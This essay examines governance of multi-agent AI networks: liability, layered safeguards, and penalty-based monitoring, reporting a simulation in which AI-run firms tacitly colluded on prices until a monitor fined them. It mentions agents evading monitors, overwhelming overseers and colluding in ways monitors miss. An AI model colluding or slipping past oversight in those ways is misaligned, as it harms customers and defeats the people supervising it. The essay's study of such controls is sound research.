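When a system of many agents causes trouble, some firm could often have expected it, because companies choose the models, the tools and many of the rules of interaction. People can blame a city for a junction that jams every evening, even though the city can't predict every traffic jam. By late 2026, several studies had shown that teams of agents can behave worse than their members, so a company that tests one agent and then releases thousands can no longer easily claim that nobody could have expected trouble.

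Whether cooperation counts as emergent can also depend on information that only the company that trained the agents has. The forum post about the tournament leaves open whether Mythos 5's cooperation was purely emergent, and includes a guess that Anthropic had deliberately trained for it to some extent. If a company trains its agents to cooperate, outsiders may be surprised by a collective that the company had good reason to expect.

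Evans and colleagues, a research team at Google, compare the growth of intelligence to that of a city. The comparison is apt in a way they don't emphasize, because cities grow without a master plan but still have landlords and water companies that residents can complain to.

The objection can go too far, however. In an open network, agents belonging to a hundred owners might each contribute a small and apparently harmless step to a serious accident. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "problem of many hands". They suggest holding the group liable as a whole, as the law does with firms. But a loose network of agents lacks a firm's legal registration and the money a firm usually has, so someone would have to arrange in advance who pays.

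### What oversight of a network would add

A rule that applies to one model can require its developer to test whether the model will help someone make a weapon, but that test can't show what a thousand copies of the model will do later, with different tools, memories and partners.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites policy research concluding that fixed pre-release checks cover such risks only partly. Speed is another problem. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) points out that current institutions rest on the assumption that people can supervise at human speed, although exchanges between agents may come to outnumber those that involve people.

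Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection for a marketplace of agents. They raise most of the main objections themselves:

| Layer | What it would include | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled connections to the outside world, registered owners, deposits, automatic pauses | The marketplace is useful only if agents can affect the outside world, and every connection is a possible escape route |
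| Agent safety | Tests for each agent, resistance to manipulation, a reliable way to stop it | Safer agents may be slower and more expensive, and so lose business |
| Monitoring | Live tracking of groups, independent inspectors, tools for tracing accidents | Agents may learn to avoid alarms, or overwhelm the people who watch them |
| Regulation | Liability, insurance, limits on monopolies, international agreements | Someone could take over the central authorities and disable the safeguards |

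Some of these measures make sense only for networks. If an agent has handed parts of its task to others, an overseer has to track and stop those parts as well as the agent itself. Another proposal is to charge agents for harming a shared resource. For example, an agent that filled a common database with near-duplicates would pay a high fee, because the duplicates would make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. Before a risky job, an agent might also have to leave a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI judge found it negligent.

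The four layers would work well together if they failed for different reasons. But the agents, the monitors and the AI judges may all run on similar models, in which case one trick could get past several layers at once.

A more basic difficulty is that someone has to build the marketplace, but Tomašev and colleagues want to guard against a network that forms without anyone building it. Moltbook's members did not have to pass a safety test or leave a deposit. The market rules would protect people from agents outside the marketplace only if governments made it hard for those agents to trade or businesses refused to deal with them.

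Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, focus on enforcement. They warn that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default." In their terms, an instruction such as "do not fix prices" is only a norm, and it becomes a rule when it includes an "or else". They propose a public chart of the penalties an agent can face, such as a warning, then a fine, then suspension, with ways to return to good standing. A monitor watches what agents do, and a separate controller applies the penalties without needing to know what the agents "think".

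The reasoning comes from game theory. If an agent would gain an amount *g* by breaking a rule and the penalty is *S*, the agent loses by breaking it as long as *S* is greater than *g*. This assumes that every violation is penalized. If the monitor catches only a fraction *p* of violations, the expected penalty is *p* × *S*, so *S* has to be greater than *g*/*p*. For example, if an agent would gain $1,000 and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the fine has to be more than $4,000.

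Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated market where two firms, each run by an AI agent, repeatedly decided how much of several goods to produce. Such firms can keep prices high without communicating if each specializes in different goods. The researchers ran the market 90 times each with no rules against this, with a written ban in the agents' instructions, and with a monitor that could issue warnings, fines and suspensions.

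Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the runs without rules, 44% of those with the written ban, and 5.6% of those with enforcement. The written ban had no reliable effect. In markets where GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion was higher with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models. The penalties were mainly warnings (303) and fines (427), with 12 suspensions.

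The effect is large, but the test was easier than it looks, because the monitor based its penalties partly on how concentrated the market was and how much each firm specialized, and the researchers measured collusion by the same two features. The result shows that agents will avoid behaviour that costs them money, but they might still find a way to collude that the monitor wasn't watching for, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. The firms' total profits fell by 16%, which suggests that customers benefited, but the fines may account for some of the fall. The simulation also had only two firms, so it can't show how well the system works with many.

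Pierucci and colleagues expect their institutional approach to work better than inspecting agents as the number of agents grows. Doubling that number would roughly quadruple the work of an inspector who checked every pair. A chart of penalties needs to be checked once, and then the monitor only has to track each agent. But a monitor that looks for collusion also has to compare agents with each other, and some group patterns don't show up in any pair. Pierucci and colleagues concede that their approach moves the problem from designing agents to designing institutions, and that the best design will vary by field.

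Fines also work only on agents or owners that have something to lose. A firm's trading agent does, but an agent that runs for an hour and leaves a note on a public wiki may not. An overseer would have to restrict such agents' access or hold their owners liable.

All these proposals need an authority that can register agents, collect fines and shut things down, so even a diffuse network would need some concentrated power. Evans and colleagues would divide that power. A labor department's AI might check a company's hiring software for bias, for example, while a court's AI checked the risk assessments of another branch of government. This is a good principle, but the market for models may not provide the independence it requires. If the department, the court and the company all bought their AI from the same supplier, the supplier's mistakes could go undetected.
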